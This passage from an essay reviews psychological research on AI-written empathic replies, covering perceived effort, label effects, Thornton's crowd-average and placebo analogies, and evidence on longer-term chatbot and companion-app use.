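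Participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies, however, thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, perhaps because its text looked more thorough. But perceived effort was more strongly linked to empathy ratings when the writer was human. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with an empathy rating 1.0 points higher for human replies and 0.6 points higher for AI replies. That fits Perry's view, though liking a reply could also make it seem more effortful.

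Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, doubt that empathy has to demand something of the person giving it to seem genuine. They cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. The person hugged would hardly feel cheated on learning that the hugger believed empathy is unlimited. This is a weak reply to Perry, because a hug still takes time and some courage, whatever the hugger believes about empathy.

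Their other suggestion is an AI that becomes attached to one user and puts that user above everyone else, so that its attention would reflect something about the person receiving it. Companion apps already imitate this attachment, but they use the same lines on other people.

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for comfort that takes no effort to give. It sets aside whether AI can really empathise, which Montemayor and colleagues deny on principle, and considers how AI's words affect the person reading them. People tire of listening, avoid strangers' troubles and favour their own group. ChatGPT showed none of these failings in the researchers' informal tests. People also tell a machine things they would hide from a person who might judge them. Someone awake with worry at three in the morning may have no friend they can reasonably ring, so the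 realistic alternative to a chatbot is often no reply at all.

Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them. They also warn that people might get used to an AI's endless patience and find their friends disappointing, or leave comforting others to AI and lose the habit. They add that unconditional sympathy could encourage someone who is treating other people badly.

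Perry and Inzlicht disagree less than this suggests, since a message can comfort someone now without showing who will help them later. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review they wrote with two colleagues, concludes that AI writes more empathic text than people do, that people rate that text lower when they know AI wrote it, and that people still prefer human empathy.

### A crowd average and a placebo

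The psychologist Mark Thornton offers a less flattering explanation of the AI's high ratings in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, published in March 2026. When many people independently guess an animal's weight, their average is usually closer than most of the individual guesses because the errors cancel out. Thornton thinks something similar happens when a model learns from millions of people's attempts to console one another. One person gives unwanted advice, another talks about their own divorce and a third says to cheer up. These mistakes vary more than the better replies do, so a model that learns what is typical loses many of the mistakes. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Thornton calls the result "a synthesis of human empathy".

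This would explain why the AI outscored individual volunteers without assuming that it feels anything. It also fits the finding that models' supportive replies resemble one another much more than people's do. But it is an analogy, and averaging can't be the whole explanation, because a reply has to fit the details of one person's message about a dog's death or a lost job, and no crowd has answered that exact message. Later training also affects how supportive a model is. Researchers could test the idea by having an editor combine ten volunteers' replies into one. If the combined reply scored as well as the AI's, the AI's lead over single volunteers would look much less remarkable.

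In a second analogy, Thornton compares empathic AI to a placebo and asks whether people should use it even if it works. A sugar pill can ease pain, but a doctor who passes it off as a drug deceives the patient, which may be wrong even if the pill helps. Thornton similarly argues that clear benefits may not be enough to justify empathic AI.

The analogy fits Rubin's experiments well, because part of the comfort there came from a false belief about who wrote the reply. It fits less well when people know the truth. Raters preferred GPT-4's replies to the crisis volunteers' 74% of the time without labels and 62% of the time when labels identified the source, so most of the AI's appeal didn't depend on a mistake about who was writing. But users may still half believe "I feel your pain" even when a label shows that a chatbot wrote it.

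### A real lack or a prejudice

The AI label barely affected ratings of replies that showed understanding, whereas a general dislike of machines should have lowered ratings of every kind of reply. This suggests that people were responding to a belief that an AI doesn't share feelings or care. Ratings can't show whether that belief is true. If a company persuaded its users that its chatbot loved them, the label effect might disappear without any change in the chatbot. Tagesson and Stenseke describe an experiment in which people found an AI more empathetic after researchers told them it had caring motives.

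Other evidence looks more like prejudice. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine* reports a study of therapy transcripts in which the human ones scored much higher once people knew which were which. They moved ahead on both empathy and factual correctness, though factual correctness has nothing to do with whether the therapist cares. This could still be partly reasonable, because readers who know that chatbots make things up may trust them less on facts.

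The supposed human in Rubin's first study was an anonymous participant whom people had no reason to expect to meet again. Perry argues that empathy is valuable for what it predicts about a relationship, but these people had no relationship with the participant. They may have been applying a habit that serves them well with friends and colleagues. Or they may value being noticed by another person for its own sake, which would explain why some would wait just for someone to read their story.

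A further experiment could help show whether people rate AI replies lower because they dislike machines or because they see a lack of effort. Participants would all get replies from the same model, labelled as coming from a person who spent ten minutes writing, a person who picked a ready-made reply in five seconds, or an AI. If the five-second replies scored as low as the AI ones, people would be penalising a lack of effort. If they scored nearly as high as the ten-minute replies, people would be favouring humans as such.

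That would explain the ratings, but if something really is missing from the AI's response, it should also affect what happens afterwards. Researchers could ask the human writers for more help a week later. If those who had made an effort were more likely to give it, their effort would have been evidence of their willingness to help. For a chatbot, the equivalent test is whether it still serves the user's interests when doing so costs its developer money.

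### Support over months

Rubin's participants had only brief exchanges, and Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* notes that longer ones still need to be studied. A single reply can't show whether the label matters less as people get used to a chatbot, or whether they start to feel that something is missing.

The evidence on longer use is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which people had less anxiety and depression after using a chatbot designed for therapy, and other work in which companion chatbots increased emotional dependence. Zhao took part in a survey of people who use the companion app Character.AI, which found that heavier reliance on companions correlated with lower well-being, but unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion.

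The answer also depends on what people would otherwise have done. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the same chatbot could look harmful or helpful depending on the alternative it is compared with. An hour with a chatbot may replace a better conversation for someone with a sympathetic spouse, but it may be an improvement for someone who would have lain awake going over the same worry. A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list therefore can't show whether the chatbot is as good as talking to a friend.

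Nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited by the Association for Psychological Science. The psychologist Desmond Ong, who worked on Rubin's studies, worries that easy comfort could relieve the loneliness that pushes people to seek company. He prefers systems such as ElliQ, a companion robot for older people that encourages its users to contact their families. Users might find ElliQ's own words less comforting than a companion app's but still speak to their families more often.
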